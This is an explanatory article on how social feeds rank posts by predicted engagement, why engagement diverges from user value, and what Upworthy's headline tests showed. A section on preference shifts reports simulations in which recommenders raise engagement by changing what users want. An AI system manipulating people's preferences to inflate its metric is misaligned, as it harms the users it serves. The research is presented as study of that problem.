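# Engagement optimization in recommender systems and the repeated revision of ranking metrics

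## How a feed is ranked and what engagement means

A recommender system is software that chooses which of a platform's items to show a person and in what order. Social networks, video sites, shops and search engines all depend on them, and a large platform runs many at once, with separate ones for the main feed, comments, suggested accounts and notifications. Early social feeds put the newest post first. Most large platforms have since switched to ordering posts by what a model predicts each user will do with them. Instagram and Twitter switched in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports a day of discussion among 18 people from seven platforms, three universities and a research institute, and it draws on both practitioners' shared experience and public evidence.

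The actions that platforms predict, such as clicks, likes, comments and minutes watched, are collectively called engagement. Engagement is easy to count, and platforms use it as a proxy for something harder to measure. What that is depends on whose interests are considered. A user may want to feel that the time was well spent, a company wants people to come back and see advertisements, and the public has an interest in what a whole population reads and believes. Platforms have changed their proxies repeatedly, often after finding that people engaged heavily with things they later said they did not value.

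### Following one request

When someone opens a social media app, the request passes through a sequence of steps before the first post appears. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs these steps from company posts, academic papers, journalism and leaks. X, formerly Twitter, has since released the code behind its For You feed, on 20 January 2026 according to *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026). The documentation, updated in May (X, 2026), describes much the same sequence.

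The platform first selects a pool of candidate posts. Automated moderation has already removed many posts that break the rules, but millions may remain, too many to examine closely, so a quick first pass cuts them to around 500. On a feed built around following, the candidates are mostly recent posts from the accounts a person follows. Other feeds search more widely, using a small, fast model that approximates the main ranking model. X uses both methods. One component holds recent posts from followed accounts, while another converts the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account.

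For each surviving candidate, a model then estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions. X's model produces fifteen such probabilities per post, including the probabilities that the user will like it, reply, repost it, linger on it, follow its author, mute its author or report it. The models can be enormous, but much of the information they use is simple. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on platform practice, names two predictors that often matter most: how often this user has engaged with similar posts, and how often other users have engaged with this one. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, which discusses Twitter's earlier open-source release, adds that live reactions to a tweet come to dominate the prediction as they accumulate. The reactions a post gets in its first few minutes therefore strongly affect who sees it afterwards.

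The platform now has many numbers per post and needs one. The value function, which engineers also call a value model or scoring function, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

A hypothetical example shows how much a feed's ranking depends on the weights. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and Post B is a neighbour's complaint about parking. The platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 2, but has yet to set a weight for comments.

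| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Post B, parking | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The photograph ranks first at the lower weight, but the parking dispute overtakes it once a comment's weight passes 2. Both columns use the same predictions, which could be perfectly accurate. They differ only in how much someone judged a comment to be worth. Facebook revised this kind of judgement in 2018.

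A platform's staff may set the weights by hand, vary them by user, or let an algorithm search for the combination that brings the most people back. Cunningham and colleagues describe that search as an unsolved statistical problem. Experiments large and long enough to reveal the effect on return visits can cover only a few combinations of weights. Past data cover many more, but users who comment a lot differ from those who don't in ways that are hard to adjust for. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that some platforms use a neural network to produce the final score. This still requires judgement, because somebody has to assign a value to each past like or follow before the network can learn from it.

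Weights can also be negative. X subtracts from a post's score based on the predicted chance that a user will block, mute or report. Most value functions also include terms unrelated to predicted behaviour, such as a penalty for posts that a classifier flags as probable spam. Lowering a post's score while leaving it on the platform is called demotion. If the platform in the example halved Post B's score because it looked like bait for comments, B would drop from 0.50 to 0.25 and the photograph would rank first again.

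The system scores each post on its own, so sorting by score alone could fill the screen with ten posts about the same quarrel. A last step therefore adjusts the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page penalizes successive posts from one author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos can appear close together. X lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors, picks the top posts, and then runs a final check for deleted posts, spam and gore.

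### Six kinds of measurement

Predicted actions are only one sort of information a platform can rank by. Cunningham and colleagues sort the available measurements into six classes.

| Class | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A person's active choice to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, repost, watch time |
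| Quality signal | A score that an item carries whoever is looking at it, with a clear good end and bad end | Spam, toxicity or informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one particular item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform as a whole, or about their attitudes in general | Satisfaction with the service, well-being |
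| User control | A setting that governs what the user sees later | Follow, block, mute a word, "see less like this" |

People often confuse the first two classes, engagement and retention. Watching a video for four minutes is engagement with that video, while opening the app again on Tuesday is retention. A platform can only infer from experiments how much any one post contributed to a person's return, which is a large part of why it ranks by actions on posts instead.

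Platforms infer users' revealed preferences from engagement and learn their stated preferences from surveys. Signals vary within both classes, and Moehring and colleagues place them on several scales, from impulsive to deliberate, from effortless to laborious and from ambiguous to clear. A reflexive like and a long comment are both engagement, but the comment takes more thought. The comment is still ambiguous, since people write at length under posts they love and posts they can't stand. The workshop participants thought that more active forms of engagement (long viewing, long comments, bookmarks) were generally better predictors of whether a user would stay.

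Surveys have a statistical advantage over likes and settings because a platform can put its questions to a random sample of users. A small minority of users produces most of the likes, and an even smaller one changes the settings. Survey answers are sparse, but a platform can train a model to predict them for everyone else, as it does with clicks. Quality signals come from paid raters, from classifiers trained on such raters' judgments, or from fixed rules, so a high score reflects a standard of quality that the user may not share.

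The classes overlap in practice. Cunningham and colleagues count a like as engagement and a block as a control, because a control directly changes the feed while a like is visible to other people. By that distinction, ten of X's fifteen predictions are engagement, five (follow, "not interested", block, mute, report) are controls, and none is a survey answer or a quality score.

### What a platform maximizes

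"The platform maximizes engagement" can mean at least four things, which Cunningham and colleagues separate by level. The highest level is the goal of a company or team, typically daily active users or revenue. The second is the holdback objective, the gain a team promises over six to twelve months, which the company measures against users who did not get the team's new features. The third is the launch objective, the change in clicks, impressions or quality that the company uses to decide whether to ship a feature after a test of one or two weeks. The lowest is the value function, which uses predictions for one user and one post, such as whether the user will click on it.

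A company's executives may care only about how many people return each day, while its ranking formula consists almost entirely of predicted likes and comments. The company could then truthfully deny that engagement is its goal, even though its formula ranks by engagement. *Ranking by engagement* describes roughly this arrangement. It says that leaders would give up much engagement for more daily users, and that teams receive short-term engagement targets mainly because those are easier to measure. Part of its evidence is that most publicly traded platforms report active users to investors each quarter, while it identifies none that reports total engagement. The essay acknowledges, however, that most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, so outsiders, and often insiders, cannot tell which one determined a decision.

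Engagement does seem to help with retention. In a 2018 presentation among the leaked Facebook Papers, an employee wrote that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever the company turned ranking off. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, also report the same employee's doubts: good ranking hides posts from people one barely knows, so there is no downside to "friending" them, and this discourages people from sharing anything personal. Measuring retention, the company's target, would not capture that loss. It also counts people who return every day to an app they wish they used less.

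### Short tests and long holdouts

Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test. They randomly assign users to the current version or the changed one and compare the two groups' average behaviour. Because assignment is random, any difference too large to be noise is an effect of the change. Moehring and colleagues estimate that large platforms may run thousands or tens of thousands of these tests a year, and many last only days or weeks.

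A holdout is a longer experiment in which the company withholds new changes from a random group of users, sometimes for years, and compares that group with everyone else. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes Facebook's holdout group as a clean control that shows the cumulative effect of many experiments.

The two methods can give opposite results for the same change. Facebook once gave a random group of users a value function with fewer quality terms, which demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements less. After a month these users were more active on most measures, with impressions (posts shown) up by about 0.4%. After two years they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from a leaked internal document and the second from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, but they do not give the size of the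 later decline. Anyone who judged by the first month would have concluded that the quality terms reduced usage and should be removed.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a change immediately makes each user 0.4% more active, but also annoys people enough that an extra 0.05% of them leave every month. After two weeks, the extra departures total 0.025%, which is probably too few to detect, so the test shows a gain. The gain and the loss cancel out at eight months. After two years, the group is about 0.8% less active than it would have been without the change.

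Users may also stay but change their behaviour as they learn what to expect. Google's search-advertising team studied how experience with advertisements makes users more or less inclined to look at them, which *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls ads blindness and sightedness. The accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), draws the general lesson that a short-term effect does not always predict the effect after users have changed their behaviour in response.

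The same delay can make a good change look bad. According to a YouTube executive, watch time was down 0.5% three weeks after YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", but by three months it was above the holdout group's level. Facebook ran a year-long test in which it sent some users far fewer notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the company's data scientists as saying that usage gradually recovered and ended higher than under the old notification policy. Both companies were reporting their own successes, and companies have less reason to publicize long tests in which usage never recovered. Still, these cases show that a two-week test can be too short. How often that happens is harder to determine because most holdout results are private.

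Holdouts also have flaws. Comparing other users with a group that missed a whole year's changes can show that the changes together did harm, but not which one was responsible. If the company neglects the old models, the held-out users get an artificially poor feed and the new version looks better than it is. Moehring and colleagues want outside auditors partly for that reason. A holdout of viewers also doesn't capture how ranking changes affect the people who make the posts, because they respond to the ranking that most of their audience gets, and both groups of viewers then see the resulting posts.

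### Goodhart's law and the strength of optimization

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a goal. For example, comments may be a fair sign of a good conversation when nobody is trying to produce them, but a worse sign after a platform starts to reward them.

How far the proxy departs from what it is meant to measure may depend on optimization strength, meaning how hard the whole system searches for items that score high on the proxy. Better prediction increases this strength, because a model that predicts replies accurately gives fewer places in the feed to posts that won't draw one. A larger pool of candidates also increases it. The top score among several million posts will usually be much more extreme than the top score among twenty posts from friends, and an extreme score is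 more likely to be partly due to the proxy's errors.

Experiments also add to the search. Progressive Hub's *Understand Integrity Work in Social Media Companies to Make Them Change* compares product development to hill-climbing because engineers change a setting slightly, check whether growth went up, and repeat. By that description, the search covers buttons, notifications and page layouts as well as the ranking formula, and it continues even if nobody changes the weights. The search can also make the measurements it depends on less reliable. In an example from Thorburn and colleagues, a platform enlarges its like button. More people press it, but each press is then weaker evidence of what they thought of the post.

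People outside the company also strengthen the optimization. Creators who believe that likes help their posts ask their followers for likes, and retailers offer a prize draw to people who reshare a post. The faster they notice what raises a post's rank, the more of the candidate pool consists of items made to score well.

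## When engagement and user value come apart

Whether optimizing harder for engagement does any good depends on whether the goal is what the user would value on reflection, what the company earns, or what is good for everyone else, including people who have never opened the app. A user may enjoy a false rumour about his neighbour, and the company may sell an advertisement beside it, but the rumour harms the neighbour.

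A change can improve a company's metrics while making its product worse for users. During an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug filled the page with very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30% (Kohavi, 2012). People who can't find an answer search again, and advertisements look more useful beside bad results. Bing measured its progress by its share of searches and its revenue, so a team that relied on those metrics would have kept the bug. The gain might not have lasted, since users can switch search engines, but a short test would not have shown that.

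Once learning systems are powerful enough, the choice of proxy strongly affects the results people see. Harry Shum, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing's research and development, made this observation when he introduced Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*.

### A user with two minds

Engagement and user value can diverge even without a profit motive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that wants only to make its users happy. The platform still sees only behaviour, so it assumes that longer sessions mean happier users. That inference can fail because people sometimes do things they don't want to do. For example, a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

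Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it correctly anticipates how sessions tend to go. Four quantities determine the outcome:

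- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self
- W, the value of spending the same time on something else
- s, the span: the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- m, the moreishness: the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self

A session then has two phases. At first the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − s) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Afterwards the user has had enough but scrolls on for as long as items keep hooking the impulsive self. That takes another m/(1 − m) items on average, each of which costs W because the user gains nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the phases gives

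expected session length = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − s) − W × m/(1 − m)

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. In a hypothetical example, W is 1, v is 2 and s is 0.8, so the user wants five items per session, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness | Unwanted items | Session length | User's utility |
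|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | none, the user quits | 0 | 0 |

Sessions double in length, and then the user leaves the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximizes engagement gives the user a utility of exactly zero. If the platform had instead kept moreishness at zero and raised the span from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions would also have averaged 10 items, but the user's utility would have been 10.

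Moreish content can also be good. If an item's value rises with its moreishness, as in v = 2 + m, the user's utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as m rises to 0.55. Utility then falls, reaching zero when m is about 0.9 and sessions run to 14.5 items. Engagement rises smoothly throughout, so it is a good guide to utility only until m reaches 0.55, and it shows no change at that point.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any set of content a platform might choose from, if the content that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the content that maximizes utility, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can arise even if the user has no impulsive self. For example, a long series of instructional videos can keep people watching because they haven't finished the job, when one short video would have been enough. If the engagement-maximizing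 content is no more moreish, its extra engagement must come from a longer span. If its items were also at least as valuable, the user would be better off with it, which contradicts the assumption that other content was best for the user.

They also show when engagement works well. Suppose that no available content has a moreishness above α, and that the average value of an item always lies within β of some common value v₀. Then maximizing engagement costs the user at most

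2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the expected session length under the content that is best for the user. Both terms shrink to nothing as α and β approach zero. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 2 and T at 5, the loss is at most about 0.6, against a utility of around 5. Whether engagement is a reasonable proxy therefore depends on what kinds of content a platform can choose among, which it can't read off its engagement data.

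Offering users more choice can leave them worse off. In an extension of the model, the user picks the next video from several thumbnails, any of which might tempt the impulsive self. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. In the cases Kleinberg and colleagues computed, the number of options that maximizes engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, but they also construct an example where it is lower.

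The model favors platforms more than it may seem to, because it assumes that users foresee how each session will go and stay away if it isn't worth it. Their utility therefore never falls below zero, but a person who always expects to spend five minutes and always spends fifty could end up with negative utility. The model also leaves out habit, so yesterday's scrolling has no effect on today's. Finally, it assumes that the reflective self's judgment counts as the whole person's, which some people will reject in the case of a silly video they enjoyed at the time.

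Retention can reveal problems that session length misses, possibly because people differ in how good their alternatives are. As content becomes more moreish, those with better alternatives leave first. A platform therefore has reason to worry if its average session gets longer while its number of users falls.

### Counting choices without their intensity

A record of people's choices can also be misleading when they choose exactly what suits them, because a click shows that someone preferred an item to the alternatives but not by how much. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies this problem with a user who never chooses on impulse.

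In their model, a platform repeatedly shows two items, and the user picks the better one or neither. Any pick counts as one unit of engagement. Popular items have moderate value for everybody. Niche items delight a small fraction of users and mildly disappoint the rest, and their average value across all users is zero. The platform doesn't know at the start who belongs to which group.

If the niche lovers are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement shows everyone two popular items forever, so the platform never finds out who would have loved something else. Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that begins by showing one item of each type. Without ever measuring utility, the second policy updates the probability that the user is a niche lover after every choice, and it switches to popular items only once that probability drops below its starting level.

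How the policies compare depends on the discount factor, which sets how much weight the platform gives to future screens. At 0, only the current screen counts. At 0.99, each later screen counts 1% less than the one before. The table shows the effect of moving from the all-popular policy to the exploring one.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
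| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

As niche lovers become very rare and the discount factor approaches 1, the exploring policy achieves almost the maximum engagement and almost the utility that users would get if the platform knew their tastes from the start. A patient platform could therefore achieve both. Exploration sacrifices little of either because a single screen usually reveals whether someone likes niche items, since a person who dislikes them picks one only about 9% of the time, and that screen still includes a popular item.

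The gain of about 50% is an average, though, and it goes to very few users. If 1% of users love niche items, the model's formula makes each such item worth 99 to them, compared with 1 for a popular item. As these users become rarer, the formula makes their preference proportionally stronger, so the average benefit stays roughly the same. Real tastes may be less lopsided. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and a platform that knew nothing about that spread in advance. A simpler explore-first policy still raised utility with little loss of engagement, as long as only a small share of users liked the niche items.

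They leave inconsistent preferences for future work, and combining the two models would complicate the favorable result. A platform that follows the exploring policy keeps showing niche items to anyone who keeps choosing them. If those items are moreish in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, the platform could mistake compulsive use for strong interest.

### Picking the best of a larger pool

A short calculation shows what can happen to the user as a platform searches through more candidates. Give each item a quality q and an amount of bait b, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The platform sees only the proxy p = q + b and picks the item with the highest p. The item's value to the user is u = q − 0.4b², so harm grows faster than the amount of bait. An item with far less bait than average also loses value, perhaps because its title is too dull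 to reveal what it contains.

The last column shows a different user, for whom bait is harmless and u is simply q.

| Items to choose from | Expected proxy score | Expected value if u = q − 0.4b² | Expected value if u = q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 0.28 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | −0.03 | 2.29 |

Choosing from ten items is much better for the first user than choosing at random. Choosing from a thousand loses most of that improvement, and choosing from a million lowers the expected value to about −1.5, far worse than a random pick.

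The reason is that quality and bait contribute equally to the proxy. An item with a proxy score of p owes half of it, on average, to each. Its expected quality is therefore p/2, while its expected squared bait is p²/4 + 1/2, where the extra half comes from the variation that remains once p is known. Substituting these into the formula for u gives an expected value of

p/2 − 0.1p² − 0.2

which peaks when p is 2.5. Beyond that score the benefit of higher quality keeps growing in proportion to p, but the cost of bait grows with its square.

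In both columns the proxy increasingly overstates what the user gets. For the user who doesn't mind bait, the gap between the proxy and the value widens from 0 to 2.29, even though each larger pool still brings a better item. Value falls only for the first user, who eventually becomes worse off as the pool grows. A growing gap requires only an error in the proxy that the platform can select on. For value to fall, the error must also harm the user, and that harm must eventually grow faster than the gain in quality.

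If the gap between engagement and user value grows but value still rises, a platform should distrust its dashboards and keep optimizing. If value falls, it should optimize less hard or change the proxy. The gap is harder to measure than a fall in value. Comments and well-being have no common unit, so a researcher has to choose a scale before subtracting one from the other, whereas detecting a fall only requires knowing which way value moved.

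By this standard, the table of moreishness above shows value falling from the first step. Besbes and colleagues describe a different case, in which users of the all-popular feed get positive value but miss a much larger benefit that nobody measures. The calculation also keeps the mixture of quality and bait fixed, whereas models of creators' responses let producers add more bait once they see that it benefits them.

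### When the system changes what people want

So far, this section has treated each user's tastes as fixed. A recommender can also raise engagement by changing them, for example by showing a lukewarm viewer so much football that he becomes a fan. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the system's own choices cause. It may be welcome, as when someone discovers jazz, but engagement metrics neither reward nor penalize the change itself. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the person remained engaged.

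Nobody can observe preferences directly, so researchers have mostly used simulations to study how recommenders change them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a toy news site. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The user's interest in the top article's topic then always rises, an assumption based on evidence that people find a false story more believable after they have seen it before. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much that topic interests them. The audience therefore changes whatever the recommender does, and the experiment tested whether the training method could make those changes faster or larger.

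Krueger and colleagues compared two ways of training recommenders to predict a user's current click. The first was ordinary training. The second trained 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection favors recommenders that happen to make their users more predictable, although nobody has changed the measure of success. With selection, accuracy improved faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The additional shift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, there was less shift with selection than under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the opportunity to score better by changing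 their users.

They also tried to fix the problem by rotating the recommenders among separate audiences, so that none could benefit from users it had changed. This worked in two simpler tests but failed on the news site.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users who gradually adopt whatever preferences they expect their feed to satisfy. They represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users were set to choose less randomly at 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement there. They compared three recommenders. The first maximized engagement at each step. The second planned ahead, using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to maximize total engagement over the whole sequence. The third also planned ahead, but its objective gave equal weight to two further scores: how much users would have valued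 the chosen items under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

| Preferences used to score the items | Step by step | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with the two further scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead produced 31% more engagement than the step-by-step one, from items that the same users would originally have valued at about nothing. The step-by-step recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less far. The third recommender's results need more caution because Carroll and colleagues had trained it to do well on the measures where it did well. They show that a planner can avoid the shift, but not that its users were better off. It also produced almost 30% less engagement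 than the ordinary planner, a loss large enough for a company to notice.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to real feeds. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues object that Carroll and colleagues borrowed a theory in which people choose convenient preferences, but did not discuss whether it describes anyone using a recommender. They also criticize another model for predicting that a user's interest in a topic will grow without limit.

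In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, a recommender's effect on people's preferences depends on how they are assumed to respond to what they see. If people come to like whatever they see often, a recommender that always picks the predicted favourite draws them towards a single item. If they instead like what exceeds their expectations and dislike what disappoints them, the same recommender makes their interest cycle between enthusiasm and boredom. If their preferences return to a baseline after a while, the recommender's choices make no lasting difference. Curmei and colleagues did not test any of these assumptions against data from a working platform, but they note that audits of real systems have not found the strong polarization that theoretical models imply.

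Adding a diversity metric may not close the gap between engagement and user value. In one study, a recommender showed people only items in the direction their tastes had just moved. For users who come to like what they see, it produced higher engagement and more varied consumption than the standard method by continually shifting their preferences.

Preference shift also makes it unclear which of a user's preferences a recommender should serve. A user may judge the same feed differently after two years on the app. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining success when a system can influence what people want. Each either leans towards allowing influence that people would not endorse or is so risk-averse that it rules out too much.

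### Asking people instead

If behaviour is an unreliable guide to what users value, a platform can ask them. Researchers who audited Twitter's ranking, for example, collected users' opinions of individual tweets. But stated preferences can also mislead. Someone may rate a documentary highly because he wants to be the kind of person who watches documentaries. Someone else may have forgotten most of what she scrolled past an hour ago and answer according to her mood. Random memory errors largely cancel out in a large sample, but a widespread wish to look well informed biases the average however many people answer. Asking about a post right after someone has seen it reduces memory errors but not this bias.

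A disagreement between answers and behaviour also has more than one explanation. Suppose a woman says she wants more foreign news but never opens any. She may want it but choose what to open on impulse, or she may have given the answer that sounded right. Her clicks and her answer can't show which. And if the feed has changed her tastes, she may sincerely approve of items that she would once have found worthless. By the end of Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users were highly engaged according to the preferences they then held, so a survey at that point would probably have recorded satisfaction.

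Even if surveys are not the final standard, they can still be useful, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out what kind of content a platform has. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with how much they do spend. In the earlier example, a user who wants five items but watches eight has watched three unwanted ones, which corresponds to a moreishness of 0.75. A platform could also check how satisfaction changes with session length. If moreishness exceeds span, the model predicts that satisfaction will fall as sessions get longer beyond some point.

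Driving unwanted use to zero would be a poor goal, however, because people who never open the app have no unwanted use either. In the version where value rises with moreishness, the best outcome for the user still includes a little over one item per session that they would rather have skipped.

Users' deliberate actions can help check both their clicks and their answers. Some platforms let people add reminders to take a break. A reminder should make little difference to someone who still wants to watch, but it gives a hooked user's reflective self a chance to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if many people quit as soon as a reminder appears, the content is probably moreish. They would draw a similar conclusion if more and more users turned the reminders on while the platform was optimizing for engagement.

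## Clicks as the measure: headline testing and clickbait in news

Readers click on a headline before they see the article, so a click reflects what they expect to find. A site that picks headlines by clicks, or a feed that ranks links by them, will therefore favour anything that raises expectations. Clickbait is a headline or thumbnail image that gets more clicks by creating an expectation the item does not meet.

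A good headline also raises clicks, but the article gives readers what they came for. False news is a separate problem because the fault is in the article, which may be invented even if the headline describes it accurately. Careful reporting can also have a misleading headline.

Suppose a site shows three headlines for the same article to 10,000 people each.

| Headline | Clicks | Readers who found what they expected | Disappointed readers |
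|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Livelier | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Teasing | 200 | 80 | 120 |

Ranking headlines by clicks puts the teasing one first, although it satisfies fewer people than the plain one. The livelier headline is harder to judge because it satisfies 30 more readers but also disappoints 20 more. Headlines can be clickbait to different degrees, which a click count doesn't measure.

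Headlines that withhold a fact are also difficult to classify. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016), which announced a Facebook ranking change, includes the example "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet". If the article names a star whose fall surprises readers, they get what they expected, and the headline is a tease but not clickbait. If it names a guest nobody has heard of, the headline is clickbait even though the article supplies the missing name. Facebook would have counted both, because its test was whether the headline left out information that people needed to understand what the article was about. This broader rule is reasonable, since a reader who only wants the name has to open a page to get it, but it also covers headlines that leave readers happy. In a 2014 tweet reproduced by Nieman Lab (2014), the journalist Charlie Warzel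 joked that clickbait now just meant "things I don't personally like", because people were already using the word loosely.

### How Upworthy chose a headline

Upworthy, an American site that began in 2012, ran a randomized test for every article it published. Technology companies and political campaigns already worked this way, but the practice was new to online media, according to Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Upworthy's staff looked for material already online that they thought deserved a larger audience, and then repackaged it in several steps:

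1. An editor wrote many headlines for the article, commonly 25.
2. The staff combined the most promising ones with images, and sometimes a short text, into about five "packages".
3. The website randomly assigned each visitor's browser session to one package and displayed it as a preview on Upworthy's own pages.
4. Software counted the sessions assigned to each package and the clicks it received.
5. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then chose a package, usually but not always the leader, or started again with new ones.
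6. From then on, every visitor saw the chosen package.

Upworthy did not calculate in advance how many visitors a test needed. The "significance" figure on its dashboard was a home-made score whose formula the engineers kept changing. Editors who stop a test when one package is ahead will sometimes stop when its lead is due to chance. Across all the tests, the average package received about 3,570 impressions and 54 clicks. With so few clicks, chance can easily make two equally good packages differ by 20% in clicks.

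Some differences were larger than that. In one test, four headlines for a video about a little girl and some cartoons drew click rates from 0.66% to 1.10%. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" got 0.83%. The winner said only that the writer had known which one she would pick and that "It Still Crushed Me", without mentioning a girl or cartoons. Viewers may have found the video well worth their time, but Upworthy's test measured only whether they clicked.

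Matias and colleagues recount that by the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all mainstream American media combined, and many other publishers had copied its style.

### Negative words and click rates

Upworthy merged with Good Worldwide in 2017, and the new owner gave its test records to researchers. The archive covers 32,487 tests between January 2013 and April 2015, with 150,817 packages, 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. It contains the headlines' wording but not the images, and has no data on individual readers or whether they liked what they read. Researchers can therefore use it to study what draws clicks, but not to identify clickbait, which would require knowing what people thought after clicking.

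Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to study emotional language. They had to use a small sample to develop their hypotheses and methods, then submit these for review before they could see the main data of 22,743 tests. After they dropped tests in which the headline never varied, 12,448 remained, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million impressions. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length, reading difficulty and date.

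In relative terms, each additional negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. One more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 impressions. That effect is too small for a single Upworthy test to have detected.

The effect also varied by emotion. Words associated with sadness raised clicks, words associated with fear lowered them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected anger and fear to raise clicks, as many earlier studies had found they do for sharing. They suggest that different emotions may drive clicking and sharing because people click in private but share in front of others. A platform that switches from rewarding clicks to rewarding shares may therefore change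 which emotions it favors in headlines.

Upworthy randomized whole headlines rather than single words. An editor who added "awful" to a headline probably changed other things too, so some of the 2.3% effect may come from features that tend to accompany negative words. Still, the basic finding has held up well. Two research groups working separately on the same archive submitted almost identical results to the same journal in the same week and then merged their papers, according to *Headlines with a negative twist boost the consumption of online news* (2023), a university press release. Their agreement is good evidence against an error in the analysis, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the data that both groups used.

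The data had a fault. Matias (2024) explains that from June 2013 to January 2014 a web cache, which stores copies of pages to handle heavy traffic, probably gave every visitor the same package until the copy expired and then moved on to the next. This may have affected 22% of the tests. Seven teams repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of their findings changed materially. Matias points out that a few thousand tests were unlikely to overturn a result drawn from more than 25,000. The suspect months also include the height of Upworthy's success, so the cleaned data provide the least evidence about the period when its style worked best.

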